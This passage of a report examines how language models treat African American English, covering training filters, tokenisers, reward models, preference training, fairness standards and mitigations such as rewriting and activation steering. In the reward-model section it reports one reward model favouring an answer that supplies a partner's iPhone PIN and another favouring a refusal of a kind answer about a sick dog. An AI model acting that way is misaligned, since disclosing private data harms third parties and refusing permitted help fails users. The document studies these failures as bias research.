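None of these experiments fully tests the two cues both separately and together. Haq and Saldías never gave a model an AAE instruction together with a Black biography, and Poole-Dayan's main biographies combined stated education with non-standard writing. A complete experiment would use four versions of each request, in standard English and in AAE, each with and without a stated race. It would show whether a chatbot that has stored the second tenant's race treats her AAE differently from the same AAE written by someone it has no information about.

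## Where in training the differences arise

To build a chatbot, developers collect and filter text, build a list of tokens, train a model to predict the next token, and then apply preference training. The second tenant's disadvantage could begin at any of these stages. Suppose she once wrote on a forum, "My landlord ain't fixed nothin' in the buildin'." A filter might have deleted the page. If the page survived, the software probably split "buildin'" into more pieces than "building", and the model may have learned less from her sentence than from a standard one. During preference training, a reward model may have favoured the wrong answers to questions written like hers.

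Most of the evidence comes from measuring finished models and collections of text. These measurements can show that a gap exists at a certain stage, but they rarely show what caused it.

### Filters and training text

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a collection of 365 million web documents. C4's makers used it to train T5, one of the models that associated AAE with words like "dirty" and "ignorant" in matched guise probing. They deleted every document that contained any word on a list of "bad" words, originally written to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. They would therefore have deleted the tenant's whole forum page if another user had sworn on it once.

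Dodge and colleagues used a program that estimates a text's dialect and found that this filter removed 42 per cent of documents in AAE, 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2 per cent of those in white-aligned English. Much of the deleted text was harmless. In a sample of 100,000 deleted documents, only 31 per cent fell into groups that were mainly sexual, and other groups were about medicine, law or politics.

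AAE was already rare in the data, and the word filter made it rarer. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, counted 447,032 AAE documents among 395 million without the filter and 280,604 among 365 million with it, so the share fell from 0.11 to 0.08 per cent. Other filters may have removed some AAE before that count. One kept only documents that a language-identification program rated at least 99 per cent likely to be English, and such programs are less accurate on AAE.

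Across the training collections in the study, the share of AAE documents ranged from 0.007 per cent in RedPajama to 0.18 per cent in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2. FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational text used as a baseline, had 0.0009 per cent. The collections are so large that even 0.12 per cent of Dolma is 3.1 million documents. Outsiders can't do the same count for GPT-4o or Llama 3, because their developers haven't released the training text.

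The counts also depend on the dialect classifier, which was trained on tweets. Three native speakers of AAE checked a sample of the C4 documents it had flagged. They found features of AAE in only 23 to 45 per cent, depending on the classifier's confidence, and the share was lowest where its confidence was highest. Many of the other documents were lists of search terms and artists such as Lil Wayne. The true share of AAE may therefore be less than half the published one, unless the classifier also missed many AAE documents.

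Some of the AAE in C4 also poorly reflects how people write. The annotators thought that 51 per cent of the texts in which they found AAE features were probably not by native speakers. Some were advertisements, including one with the line "Ball out by clicking the link below". About 12 per cent of the flagged documents shared passages with hip hop lyrics. Such text might help explain why native speakers found chatbots' imitations of their dialects exaggerated, but the study didn't test this. The annotators also marked about a quarter of the texts as stereotyping, but that figure is unreliable because they agreed with each other no better than chance.

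Many newer filters use a model to score each document. Deas and colleagues ran 16 of them on text from RedPajama-v2, and 13 favoured standard English over AAE. But the AAE sample consisted of texts that the dialect classifier rated at least 80% likely to be AAE, and in C4 fewer than a third of texts rated that highly had any AAE features. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, the filters were often rejecting lists of search terms, as they are meant to. In a second test, 11 of the 16 gave transcripts of real AAE conversations better scores than AAE tweets or hip hop lyrics. Few web pages contain such transcripts, so Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters.

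Some filters favour documents that resemble a sample of "good" text. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) examined the filter for GPT-3, which favours text that resembles Wikipedia and mainstream news. The filter gave higher scores to text by authors from wealthy, urban and educated backgrounds, although these factors explained little of the variation in scores. This kind of filter doesn't always disadvantage AAE. In Deas and colleagues' test, two of the three filters that did not favour standard English also used Wikipedia as an example of good text.

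### Toxicity classifiers

Developers also filter out hateful or insulting text, and the classifiers they use can mistake AAE for abuse. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a classifier on each of five sets of tweets that people had labelled for abuse. They then ran the classifiers on tweets by users whose language was typical of Black or white Americans. One classifier labelled 17 per cent of the Black-aligned tweets offensive, compared with 6.5 per cent of the white-aligned ones.

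The two groups may have written about different things, and the Black-aligned tweets contained more of the words that such classifiers detect. To account for this, the researchers also compared tweets containing the same slur or swear word. The gap shrank in most cases but didn't disappear.

The bias seems to start with the people who label the tweets. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap et al. (2019) found that models trained on such labels were up to twice as likely to call AAE tweets offensive as other tweets. Telling annotators that a tweet was in AAE made them significantly less likely to label it offensive. They may have understood the tweets better, or they may not have wanted to seem prejudiced.

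In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-2 extra training on online comments that annotators had labelled non-toxic, one of the detoxification methods they tested. They then measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable to the model. Perplexity rose on harmless tweets in standard English, and it rose more on African American English (AAE) versions of the same tweets.

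Of the studies described here, this comes closest to a controlled experiment on filtering, because the researchers changed the training text and measured the model before and after. But the new text consisted of comments and the test used tweets, so the change of source could explain some of the increase. Training another copy of GPT-2 on unfiltered comments would have shown how much.

The most dramatic number in the paper comes from GeDi, a method that adjusts the probabilities of the next token as the model writes and involves no further training of the model itself. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on standard English to begin with. At a very strong setting, GeDi raised that ratio to almost 400.

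### How words become tokens

If the tenant's forum post passes the filters, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters. It finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large sample of text, joins them into a new piece, and repeats this many thousands of times.

Suppose the sample contains "building" 50 times, "build" 30 times and "buildin'" once. The letters of "build" occur together 81 times, so the program soon joins them into one piece. It also joins the letters of "ing", a common ending. It can then join "build" and "ing", which occur together 50 times. The parts of "buildin'" occur together only once, so the tenant's spelling remains three tokens, "build", "in" and an apostrophe, while "building" is one.

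*The Dialect Tax*, the August 2026 paper that repeated the ReDial reasoning test, measured this difference on paired tweets. The AAE tweets averaged 0.07 more tokens per word, or about seven more in a 100-word message. The difference appeared in all seven tokenisers in the study, from GPT-2's to GPT-5's.

Extra tokens don't match the disadvantage very well, however. When a program rewrote sentences into dialects, the AAE, Appalachian and Chicano versions tended to have more tokens than the standard ones, while the Indian and Singaporean versions had fewer. Yet Indian and Singaporean English had the largest drops in the email assistants' multi-step conversations. According to the paper, the dialects with more tokens also belong to groups with lower incomes in the United States. This link could easily be a coincidence, since there are only five dialects and no suggested mechanism.

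A more direct test gave nine chat models the ReDial problems one character at a time. "Building" and "buildin'" each became eight characters, so the usual splitting into tokens could no longer put AAE at a disadvantage. If that splitting caused the accuracy gap, the gap should have shrunk. It widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. In 93 per cent of the pairs, the models were still less certain about the next token in AAE. The paper's introduction says that the gap in how models process the input narrowed, but its results show no consistent change.

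The experiment is good evidence that how words are split when a model reads a prompt isn't the main cause. The tokeniser could still contribute, because the models were trained on text split in the usual way. If a model learned little about "buildin'" because the word always came in three pieces, spelling it out later would not fix that.

A simple classifier could also identify the dialect from the nine models' internal states, more than 99 per cent of the time with normal tokens and still at least 86 per cent of the time with single characters. As with phrasing associated with women and men, this doesn't show that the models treat the texts unfairly, because texts that differ in so many words are easy to tell apart.

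### How well models predict AAE

During training, a model's loss measures how badly it predicts the actual text:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all the tokens before it)

Here n is the number of tokens, and the logarithm is natural, so the loss is in nats. *The Dialect Tax* measured the loss of nine base models, which had not yet had preference training, on 1,200 paired ReDial problems. All nine had a higher loss on the AAE versions, by about 0.56 nats on average.

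Since e^0.56 is about 1.75, the models gave the typical token in the AAE versions a probability about 1.75 times lower than the typical token in the standard versions. If the typical probability in standard English were 35 per cent, it would be 20 per cent in AAE. "Typical" means the geometric mean, because the loss averages logarithms, and a few very unlikely tokens can pull that mean down a lot. The result agrees with the older perplexity figures for Llama 3.1 70B, 9.4 for standard English and 17.5 for AAE, which imply a gap of 0.62 nats.

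The simplest explanation for the models' higher loss on AAE is that they were trained on little of it, but there are at least two others. One is that AAE spelling varies more, so even a perfect model of the dialect couldn't always predict whether the next word would be "nothing" or "nothin'". An even choice between two spellings adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the loss for that word. If one token in ten involved such a choice, the average loss would rise by only 0.07 nats, so spelling probably explains a small part of the gap.

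Another possibility is that the models had already seen the standard versions. ReDial's problems come from public tests, and such tests end up in training text. Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for exact copies of questions from several other tests and found between 2 and 54 per cent of them, depending on the test. A memorised question would be very predictable to a model, but the model couldn't have memorised the AAE version before anyone wrote it. New problems, written in both dialects after the models' training ended, would avoid this difficulty.

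### Whether models learn less from AAE

*The Dialect Tax* goes further and argues that AAE is harder for models to learn from. The evidence comes from gradients. For each document, the training procedure calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the model's billions of internal numbers. This long list of values is the document's gradient, and it determines how training on that document would change the model. The paper compares two gradients g and h by the angle between them:

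similarity = (g · h) / (|g| × |h|)

A result of 1 means that both documents would push the model in the same direction, and 0 means that the directions have nothing in common. The paper used compressed versions of the gradients, which approximately preserve these similarities. The table compares a standard ReDial problem with several other texts.

| Other text | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| An unrelated problem in standard English | 0.57 |
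| The same problem with 5% of characters replaced | 0.50 |
| The same problem with random characters inserted | 0.47 |
| The same problem with 15% of characters deleted | 0.36 |
| The same problem in AAE | 0.35 |
| The same problem with random capitals | 0.34 |
| The same problem with every other letter a capital | 0.29 |

Training on a standard English problem thus changes the model in a way more similar to training on an entirely different standard English problem than to training on the AAE version of the same problem. The paper takes this to mean that models find AAE versions harder to learn from. That doesn't follow, because similarity measures the direction of the change and doesn't measure how much the model learns.

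A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each gradient has two parts at right angles, one for the text's form, which makes up 57 per cent of the squared length, and one for its content, which makes up the other 43 per cent. The similarity is then 0.57 between the gradients of two unrelated problems in standard English, which share only form, and 0.43 between those of two versions of one problem in completely different dialects, which share only content. The dialect pair would be less similar even if the model learned the content equally well from both versions. If the form part of the AAE gradient were 38 per cent longer, as it might be when the form is less familiar, the dialect pair's similarity would drop to 0.35.

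The low similarity may even be a sign of useful learning, because a model that predicts "ain't" and "nothin'" poorly must change in a different way from one training on standard English. Similarity was also almost unrelated to whether models solved the problems, averaging 0.348 when they solved both versions and 0.354 when they got at least one wrong.

Researchers could test learning directly by training two copies of a model on the same invented facts, one in AAE and one in standard English, and then questioning both copies in both dialects. If the copy trained on AAE answered fewer questions correctly even when they were in AAE, the paper's interpretation would have much better support.

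### Dialect compared with noise

Accuracy is a better guide to harm. On the ReDial problems, AAE lowered the models' accuracy by 3.09 points on average, while random errors and translation into other languages lowered it by only 0.04 to 1.23 points. (GPT-5.5 also lost 3.1 points in the ReDial re-run, but this comparison used smaller open models.)

Unfamiliar text alone doesn't explain the loss. Deleting 15 per cent of the characters in the problems caused a smaller loss than rewriting them in AAE, even though it made the text less predictable, with perplexity typically 2.06 times the original rather than 1.65 times. Lin and colleagues found the same when they added typing errors to standard problems.

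The models' internal states don't explain the drop in accuracy either. In the last layer, the states for the AAE versions were closer to those for the standard versions than the states for any other rewrite that kept the meaning, but accuracy fell the most on the AAE versions.

Faulty rewriting in AAE could again explain some of the difference, since random errors don't change word order or word choice. The accuracy losses from translation are also surprisingly small, given that the languages included Khmer and Yoruba, which small models tend to handle badly. Perhaps some of the models solved so few problems in standard English that they had little accuracy to lose.

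### Reward models

Preference training could add to the gap if the reward model scores answers less accurately when requests are in AAE. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 requests, measuring how often they gave the better of two answers the higher score. After a program converted the requests and both answers into AAE, average accuracy fell by four percentage points, and the drop was significant for 12 of the models.

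When a request read "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", a reward model correctly ranked a refusal higher. When the request was in African American English (AAE), "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the same model ranked an answer that supplied a PIN higher. For another AAE request, about putting a sick dog to sleep, a different model ranked a refusal above a kind and practical answer.

A weakness of the design is that these reward models had to judge answers in computer-generated AAE, whereas chatbots usually answer AAE in standard English. One answer, for example, invited the user to "uploat" blood test results. The models may have been worse at judging strange answers, rather than at understanding the requests. A test closer to normal use would have put only the request in AAE.

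Mire and colleagues also compared the scores for AAE and standard versions of the same text. With computer-generated AAE, all 17 models scored standard English higher, mostly by a wide margin. With 2,365 pairs written by people, six models scored standard English higher, nine scored AAE higher, and two showed no clear difference. The wide margins in the first test may therefore be partly due to unnatural text. But the second test was also artificial, because the models scored each text without a request before it.

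When the request was in AAE, every reward model scored an answer in standard English higher than the same answer in AAE. This could help explain why GPT-3.5 replied to nearly everyone in standard English. Here too, though, a program produced the AAE answers.

*The Dialect Tax* found a less stable pattern in ten reward models. It paired each ReDial problem with its correct answer, changed only the problem's dialect, and compared the scores. A positive number means the answer scored higher after the standard version.

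| Task | Average difference in score |
|---|---|
| Programming | +0.43 |
| Maths | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

The direction also varied between models. Two reward models built on different versions of Llama 3.1 8B had average differences of +0.41 and −0.19.

These differences may have no effect on a chatbot. Reward models learn only to compare answers to the same request, and if every answer to the AAE version scores 0.43 lower, the same answer still scores highest. Mire and colleagues' accuracy test is more relevant because it checks which of two answers to the same request scores higher.

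In the same paper, the reward models also scored single tokens as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Tokens found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher than those found only in standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". Neither "Calculate" nor "regardless" is a likely answer to that question in any dialect, so this result is weak evidence about how reward models treat people who write in AAE.

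### Preference training on Llama 3

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, studied preference training by doing it themselves. They started with the base version of Llama 3 8B and a collection of preferences about helpful and harmless answers from Anthropic, the company behind Claude. They applied three methods separately:

- DPO (direct preference optimisation) uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable and the rejected one less so, without a separate reward model.
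- ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) also learns directly from the pairs, and at the same time trains the model to write the preferred answers.
- RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) has the model write several answers, four in this case. A reward model scores them, and each answer becomes more or less probable depending on whether it beats the average of the others.

The researchers measured covert associations with AAE by matched guise probing, and overt associations by naming a racial group, both before and after training. Before training, Llama 3 associated AAE with both very unfavourable and very favourable traits, and standard English with neutral ones. None of the three methods changed this pattern much, though overt associations changed more.

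The table shows the average change in association scores for personality traits after DPO, with the standard deviation of the changes.

| Training | Paired tweets (covert) | Unpaired tweets (covert) | Named group (overt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on Llama 3 | +0.175 ± 0.031 | −0.026 ± 0.201 | −0.365 ± 0.232 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO on Llama 3 | +0.053 ± 0.005 | +0.044 ± 0.005 | −0.032 ± 0.005 |
| DPO on Llama 3 with AAE data | +0.157 ± 0.020 | +0.257 ± 0.079 | +0.007 ± 0.014 |
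| DPO on Mistral 7B | +0.044 ± 0.003 | −0.028 ± 0.007 | −0.116 ± 0.029 |

The standard deviations matter more than the averages. If the scores for "lazy" and "brilliant" both rise by 0.175, the model connects AAE with laziness rather than brilliance as much as before. For Llama 3 with DPO alone, the changes varied little between traits in the paired tweets (a standard deviation of 0.031), but much more in the unpaired tweets (0.201) and for named groups (0.232). The claim that covert associations resist training therefore depends partly on which texts the researchers used.

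Developers normally fine-tune a model on example answers before applying DPO. When Barnhart's team did so, the changes in both kinds of association were small and uniform in all three tests.

The experiment therefore supports only part of Hofmann and colleagues' claim that preference training hides prejudice without removing it. The covert associations mostly survived, but the traits most strongly associated with Black people remained unfavourable on average in every model, whereas Hofmann and colleagues found favourable ones in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

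The researchers also tested whether more exposure to AAE would help. They had GPT-3.5 translate 74,806 of the preference examples into AAE and trained Llama 3 on the translations. The scores shifted towards AAE, but the overall pattern stayed the same. This doesn't rule out an effect of real AAE, because native speakers had found GPT-3.5's imitations of dialects stereotyped.

The training was also light. Barnhart and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original model fixed and trains a small set of added numbers, and most runs went through the data only once. The preferences concerned general helpfulness and harmlessness. If no example contrasts a fair answer to an AAE speaker with an unfair one, preference training is unlikely to change how the model treats the dialect. Meta's own chat version of Llama 3, which had far more training, came closer to treating traits alike but associated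 nearly all of them with standard English.

### Causes and correlations

Training on text alone is enough to give models covert stereotypes about AAE and make them predict AAE text less well, since base models show both problems before preference training. Experiments have also shown that telling annotators a tweet's dialect changes their toxicity labels, and that an accuracy gap remains when a model reads text as individual characters. Xu and colleagues showed that further training can make a model worse at predicting AAE, but their experiment does not show how much of the effect comes from filtering.

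The rarity of AAE in training data plausibly causes worse answers, but the evidence is correlational. AAE was rare in every collection that Deas and colleagues studied, so there is no model trained on plenty of it to compare with the others. The evidence on reward models is also indirect, because neither study trained a chatbot on the biased scores and then checked its answers.

A controlled experiment would train models from scratch with the same design and amount of text, changing one thing at a time. One version could use C4 as it is, with AAE in 0.08 per cent of documents. A second could restore the AAE documents that the word filter removed, which would raise the share to about 0.12 per cent. If the two performed alike, the filter would not be an important cause on its own. A third version could contain 1 per cent AAE by native speakers, and a fourth could contain 1 per cent equally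 casual text in standard English, to separate the effect of dialect from that of informality.

Each version would need several training runs, because models also differ by chance. If the accuracy gap had a standard deviation of about one point across otherwise identical runs, researchers would need about 16 runs of each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-point change. That is affordable only with small models, which can't solve many of the ReDial problems. Researchers could instead ask these models simple questions about meaning, such as who received the money in "I been paid him".

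The same design could test the other suspected causes. Rebuilding the token list from text with more AAE, while keeping the training text the same, would show whether how words are split affects what a model learns. Giving each version identical preference training would show whether that stage widens or narrows the gap. The results might not hold for models thousands of times larger, which see far more AAE in total even when its share of the training text is just as small.

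## What equal treatment would require and what reduces the gap

A developer who wants a chatbot to treat the two tenants equally has to decide what that means. There are at least four possible standards:

- *The same answer.* Both tenants get the same facts and advice in the same tone, however they phrase the question.
- *Equal quality.* The answers can differ, but they are equally correct, complete and respectful.
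- *The user's own variety.* The chatbot answers AAE in AAE and standard English in standard English.
- *The user's choice.* The chatbot writes in whatever variety and register the user asks for.

Other requests separate these standards better than the deposit question does. If a user types, "yo need a letter to the small claims court abt my deposit", the chatbot should write the same letter it would write for a more formal request, because the court expects a formal letter. It could reasonably use the user's own variety of English when talking to her, but not in the letter.

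Suppose a learner of English asks, "I have pain in stomach since three day, what I must do?" She might not understand the answer a fluent speaker would get. An equally good answer can use shorter sentences and more common words, as long as it still lists the symptoms that mean she should go to hospital.

A shop worker writes, "I be training the new people. Write me a cover letter." She probably wants the letter in standard English, and it should say that she regularly trains new staff. If the chatbot takes "be training" to mean something she is doing this week, the letter will be in the language she wants but will understate her experience. Letting users choose the language of the answer doesn't prevent this kind of misreading.

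Finally, suppose two people ask whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets, one in AAE and one in standard English. Each can choose how the answer is worded, but both should get the same advice because it depends only on facts, such as whether the drugs interact.

Requiring equal quality gives a sensible result in all four cases, but someone has to define quality, and a developer could reach equality by making the better answers worse. A workable combination is to hold everyone's facts and advice to the level that users writing in standard English now get, and to let users choose the language.

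### Adapting to the way people write

Register often shows what a user wants. Someone who types "quick q, can he keep my deposit??" probably wants a short answer, and someone who writes three careful paragraphs will probably read a longer one. People routinely adapt to each other this way. A chatbot that ignored register would serve many users worse, including the learner.

The objection is that a chatbot may infer too much from dialect. Dialect is weaker evidence than register of what someone wants, because it mostly reflects where and with whom she grew up. If the chatbot associates the second tenant's AAE with little schooling and leaves out the statute, she can't correct the mistake, because she sees neither the inference nor the fuller answer. Dialect and register do overlap, since someone who uses both AAE and standard English may choose AAE because she thinks of the chat as informal,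 but that would justify only a more relaxed tone, not leaving out the statute.

How sure the chatbot should be depends on what a wrong guess costs. Let p be the probability that a user who writes in a certain way wants a simpler answer, g the gain if she does, and c the cost if she doesn't. Simplifying is worthwhile on average when

p × g > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p > c / (g + c)

Shorter sentences may help a user who wants them about as much as they harm one who doesn't, so a chatbot can use them when the probability that the user wants them is above 50 per cent. If leaving out the name of the court harms a user who wants it 19 times as much as the shorter answer helps one who doesn't, the probability that the user doesn't want the name would have to be above 95 per cent. A few features of grammar can't support that much confidence about what someone wants to know.

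The chatbot can also reduce the harm from a wrong guess by mentioning what it left out. If it says, "That's the short version, and I can add the statute and the court's address," the user can ask for those details.

### What dialect speakers want

In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans which language they would want an AI system to use in several situations, such as help at work, customer service and text message autocomplete. Participants could choose standard English every time, AAE every time, automatic detection, a setting they control, or no preference as long as the system works.

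In most answers, people preferred standard English or a setting the user controls. They especially favoured standard English for email and were more open to AAE in casual contexts. Automatic detection was more acceptable for text messages than elsewhere. This makes sense because a phone that completes a sentence has to use some variety of English, and the user can see the suggestion before sending it.

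The same researchers had 228 Black Americans rate continuations of interviews and tweets, some written by people and some by GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral. On a scale from −2 to 2, GPT-4o mini's continuations of AAE interviews scored 1.18 for containing features of AAE, compared with 0.18 for the speakers' real words. Sandoval and colleagues take the ratings as a sign that models can write credible AAE. But a score so far above the real speakers' may mean that the model exaggerates the dialect, which native speakers complained about in ChatGPT's earlier imitations. On average, the raters didn't find the models' AAE mocking, except in Llama's continuations of tweets, which scored 0.14 for mockery, compared with −0.79 for the real tweets.

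People may also react differently when they have to rely on the system. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) showed 498 AAE speakers two short videos and asked them hard questions about details, such as the colour of a watch. Participants received suggestions in standard English for one video and in AAE for the other. They could accept each suggestion or work out the answer themselves. The suggestions came from a prepared list rather than a live chatbot.

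Participants accepted slightly more suggestions in standard English (d = 0.12). They also trusted the standard English system more (d = 0.19) and found it less frustrating (d = 0.21). When asked to choose between the two, they preferred standard English by a wider margin (d = 0.44). One participant said the AAE system "sounds like a joke", while another said its answers "felt more like me talking".

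These figures leave out about 100 people who didn't perceive the difference between the systems as the researchers intended. Excluding them could exaggerate the reaction to AAE, because someone who doesn't notice a dialect is unlikely to object to it. The task also matters, since a factual quiz gives people little reason to want a chatty assistant. A parallel group of 487 people who use queer slang had no overall preference between standard English and their own slang, but felt more connected to the system that used the slang.

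In *Finding A Voice* (2025), chatbots that used heavy AAE got much lower ratings than those that used a little, especially for inoffensiveness. The heavy version had many more spellings that imitate pronunciation, which the researchers think made it a caricature. They also suggest that people may prefer standard English from machines because machines have nearly always used it. If so, the preference could change.

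For *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues interviewed 13 Black Americans and watched them use Google Docs and ChatGPT. Participants found it hurtful when software marked common names and AAE expressions as errors. They were also uncomfortable when it imitated AAE, and wondered what it had assumed about them and why. Yet many valued its help with sounding professional. Eleven of the 13 had a college degree, and the researchers recruited participants partly through the lead researcher's social media and group chats, so other Black Americans may feel differently.

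These studies support standard English as the default for the chatbot's replies, with AAE available on request. They don't suggest that AAE speakers would accept being misunderstood when they write in AAE. The second tenant may well want a reply in standard English, but she still needs the chatbot to interpret "I been paid him" correctly.

### Asking users to write differently

The easiest remedy for a developer is to advise people to write direct requests in standard English, but that shifts the work to users. If the second tenant takes half a minute to rewrite each question and asks ten a week, she will spend more than four hours a year rewriting them.

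Van Koevering and Field argue that users can't easily avoid phrasing associated with women, because these habits are largely unconscious. This is a good reason not to expect people to write differently without help, although anyone can delete a "maybe" once they know it matters. The harder problem is that users don't know which words affected their answer. Deleting a hedge can also remove information. In "I think I signed the lease in March", the words "I think" indicate that the date needs checking.

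### Rewriting the request automatically

Software can do the rewriting instead. Klisura, Bernaga Torres and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Agent Framework for Mitigating Dialect Biases in Privacy Policy Question-Answering Systems*, built a system that answers questions about what companies do with personal data. It uses one language model in two roles, which the researchers call agents:

1. The dialect agent gets a short description of the user's dialect and translates the question into standard English.
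2. The privacy agent answers the translated question from an extract of the company's policy.
3. The dialect agent compares the answer with the original question. If it finds a misunderstanding, it sends the answer back for revision, at most twice.

The researchers tested the system on PrivacyQA, a set of 1,750 questions for which a model has to pick out the sentences in a policy that answer the question. They measured success with the F1 score:

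F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the sentences the model chose that are right, and recall is the share of the right sentences that the model chose. F1 combines the two, and the table gives GPT-4o mini's F1 scores multiplied by 100. The dialect column averages the scores for rural AAE and the English of Jamaica, Wales, south-west England and Aboriginal Australians.

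| Method | Standard English | Five dialects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 39.4 | 32.4 | 7.0 |
| Two agents | 60.1 | 58.4 | 1.7 |
| One model, with worked examples | 60.5 | 55.7 | 4.8 |
| Two agents, with worked examples | 61.1 | 59.6 | 1.5 |

Between the first two rows, the score for standard English rose by about 21 points along with the dialect scores, even though the standard English questions didn't need translating. Most of the improvement must therefore have another cause, such as the more detailed instructions or the second look at each answer. The last two rows are a fairer test. Standard English gained only 0.6 points while the dialects gained 3.9, so the system did narrow the gap.

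Klisura and colleagues' method may have narrowed the gap by less than the table suggests. Their main results cover the five dialects that scored lowest before the change, and some of those scores may have been low by chance and would have risen on a retest anyway. All the dialect questions also came from Multi-VALUE, which generates dialect text with fixed rules, and reversing those rules is easier than translating what people really write.

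The method can also do harm. Without worked examples, the dialect agent overrode the first answer to 23 per cent of the questions. Of these changes, 63 per cent corrected an error and 24 per cent introduced one, which would mean about 146 corrections and 55 new errors per 1,000 questions. With a DeepSeek model and worked examples, the score for rural AAE rose from 54.9 to 60.6, but the score for standard English fell from 58.1 to 53.3, which reversed the gap.

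The translation step seems to work nearly as well when the user's dialect isn't specified, which matters because a company could find it out only by asking or guessing. When the researchers told the dialect agent only that it was an expert in English dialects, the average final score was 58.9, compared with 59.7 when they gave it the full description.

A greater danger is that the translation is wrong. If the dialect agent turns "I been paid him" into "I have been paid", the second agent will answer the wrong question. The comparison with the original could catch the error, but the same model does both jobs and could misread the sentence the same way twice. It would be safer to show the user how the chatbot understood the facts ("You paid him a long time ago, is that right?") without presenting it as a correction of her English.

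Klisura and colleagues themselves warn that translating everything into standard English may reinforce its dominance. A chatbot can avoid part of this problem by using the translation internally and replying in another variety.

Similar rewriting is possible in other languages. *Dialect Normalization using Large Language Models and Morphological Rules* (2025) describes how researchers turned Greek dialect proverbs into standard Greek. Three native speakers judged the results and preferred the version from GPT-4o combined with hand-written rules about 90 per cent of the time. This suggests that the rewriting can be good, but the speakers didn't judge whether it led to better answers.

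### The audit behind activation steering

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* audited six open-weight models with its collection of real AAE tweets and standard English translations. It then used activation steering, which changes a model's internal state while it writes, to make models continue AAE text in AAE.

The researchers split each tweet into a beginning and an ending. For example, after the AAE beginning "But I ain't doing no dishes", a model could choose between "Imma stay in my room" and "I'm going to stay in my room". Four of the six models chose the standard ending more often, even after an AAE beginning. Gemma 3 chose the AAE ending 63 per cent of the time, and the DeepSeek model chose each ending about half the time, regardless of the beginning.

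This result depends on where the researchers cut the sentences. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, chose the AAE ending 40 per cent of the time with the main method and 60 per cent with another way of splitting the tweets. The researchers explain that other cuts can leave repeated or missing words where the two dialects meet, so models avoid the mismatched ending because it is ungrammatical. For this reason they rely more on a measure based on probabilities. Let s and a be the standard and AAE beginnings, and S and A the two endings. For each tweet, the measure is

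[log P(S | s) − log P(A | s)] − [log P(A | a) − log P(S | a)]

The first bracket shows how much the model favours the matching ending after a standard beginning, and the second shows the same after an AAE beginning. The average was positive for all six models, which the researchers interpret as a preference for standard English. But the terms can be rearranged:

log P(S | s) + log P(S | a) − log P(A | s) − log P(A | a)

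This measure adds up how much more predictable the standard ending is after each of the two beginnings. Because AAE spelling varies more, a model that adapted perfectly to each writer could still get a positive score, so a positive score isn't good evidence that models "correct" AAE.

Of the AAE features examined in the audit, negative concord, as in "ain't nobody", was associated with the largest scores in every model.

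### How steering works

At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers called its internal state. The researchers recorded this list at the end of 7,000 AAE beginnings and their standard counterparts. At each layer, they subtracted the standard list from the AAE list and averaged the differences.

Suppose the state had only two numbers, and the differences for two pairs were (2, 5) and (4, 3). The average is (3, 4), and its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing the average by its length gives the dialect direction, (0.6, 0.8), which points from standard English towards AAE.

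Next, the researchers looked for the layers where a push in this direction would have the most effect. They added random noise to the AAE features in a sentence and then restored the original state at one layer at a time. If restoring a layer made the AAE ending more likely again, that layer probably helps the model match the dialect. They chose the four layers with the largest effect.

When the model writes, the software changes the state h at each of these layers:

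h′ = h + β × w × v

Here v is the dialect direction, w is larger for the more important layers, and β sets the overall strength. With β × w = 0.5, the example would add (0.3, 0.4) to the state. Steering doesn't change the model's parameters, so a developer can switch it off at any time.

### What steering achieved

The researchers tested steering on 2,000 pairs they hadn't used to find the direction, and compared it with fine-tuning on 7,000 AAE and standard examples. The table shows how often each model chose the AAE ending after an AAE beginning.

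| Model | In the audit | Before treatment | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.4% | 42.9% | 51.8% | 61.0% |
| Phi-4 | 40.1% | 39.3% | 45.1% | 58.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 43.4% | 29.5% | 41.6% | 50.1% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 30.4% | 32.6% | 42.7% | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 50.5% | 43.8% | 50.9% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.6% | 41.3% | 53.7% | 65.4% |

Steering raised the share by 18 to 24 points, more than fine-tuning did for any model. Telling the model to treat the dialects as equivalent, or showing it four examples, raised the share by at most 10 points.

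The first two columns should be nearly equal, because both are for untreated models. For Gemma 3 they differ by more than 20 points, although the margin of error with 2,000 pairs is only about two points. The researchers warn that the two tests used different tweets and aren't directly comparable, but a random choice of tweets can't explain a difference that large. Steered Gemma did no better than untreated Gemma had done in the audit. The last three columns are safer to compare because they come from the same test.

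Steering also made the models more likely to give the AAE and standard versions of a tweet the same sentiment label. For Phi-4, agreement rose from 74 to 86 per cent. Agreement doesn't measure accuracy, though, since a model that labelled every tweet neutral would reach 100 per cent.

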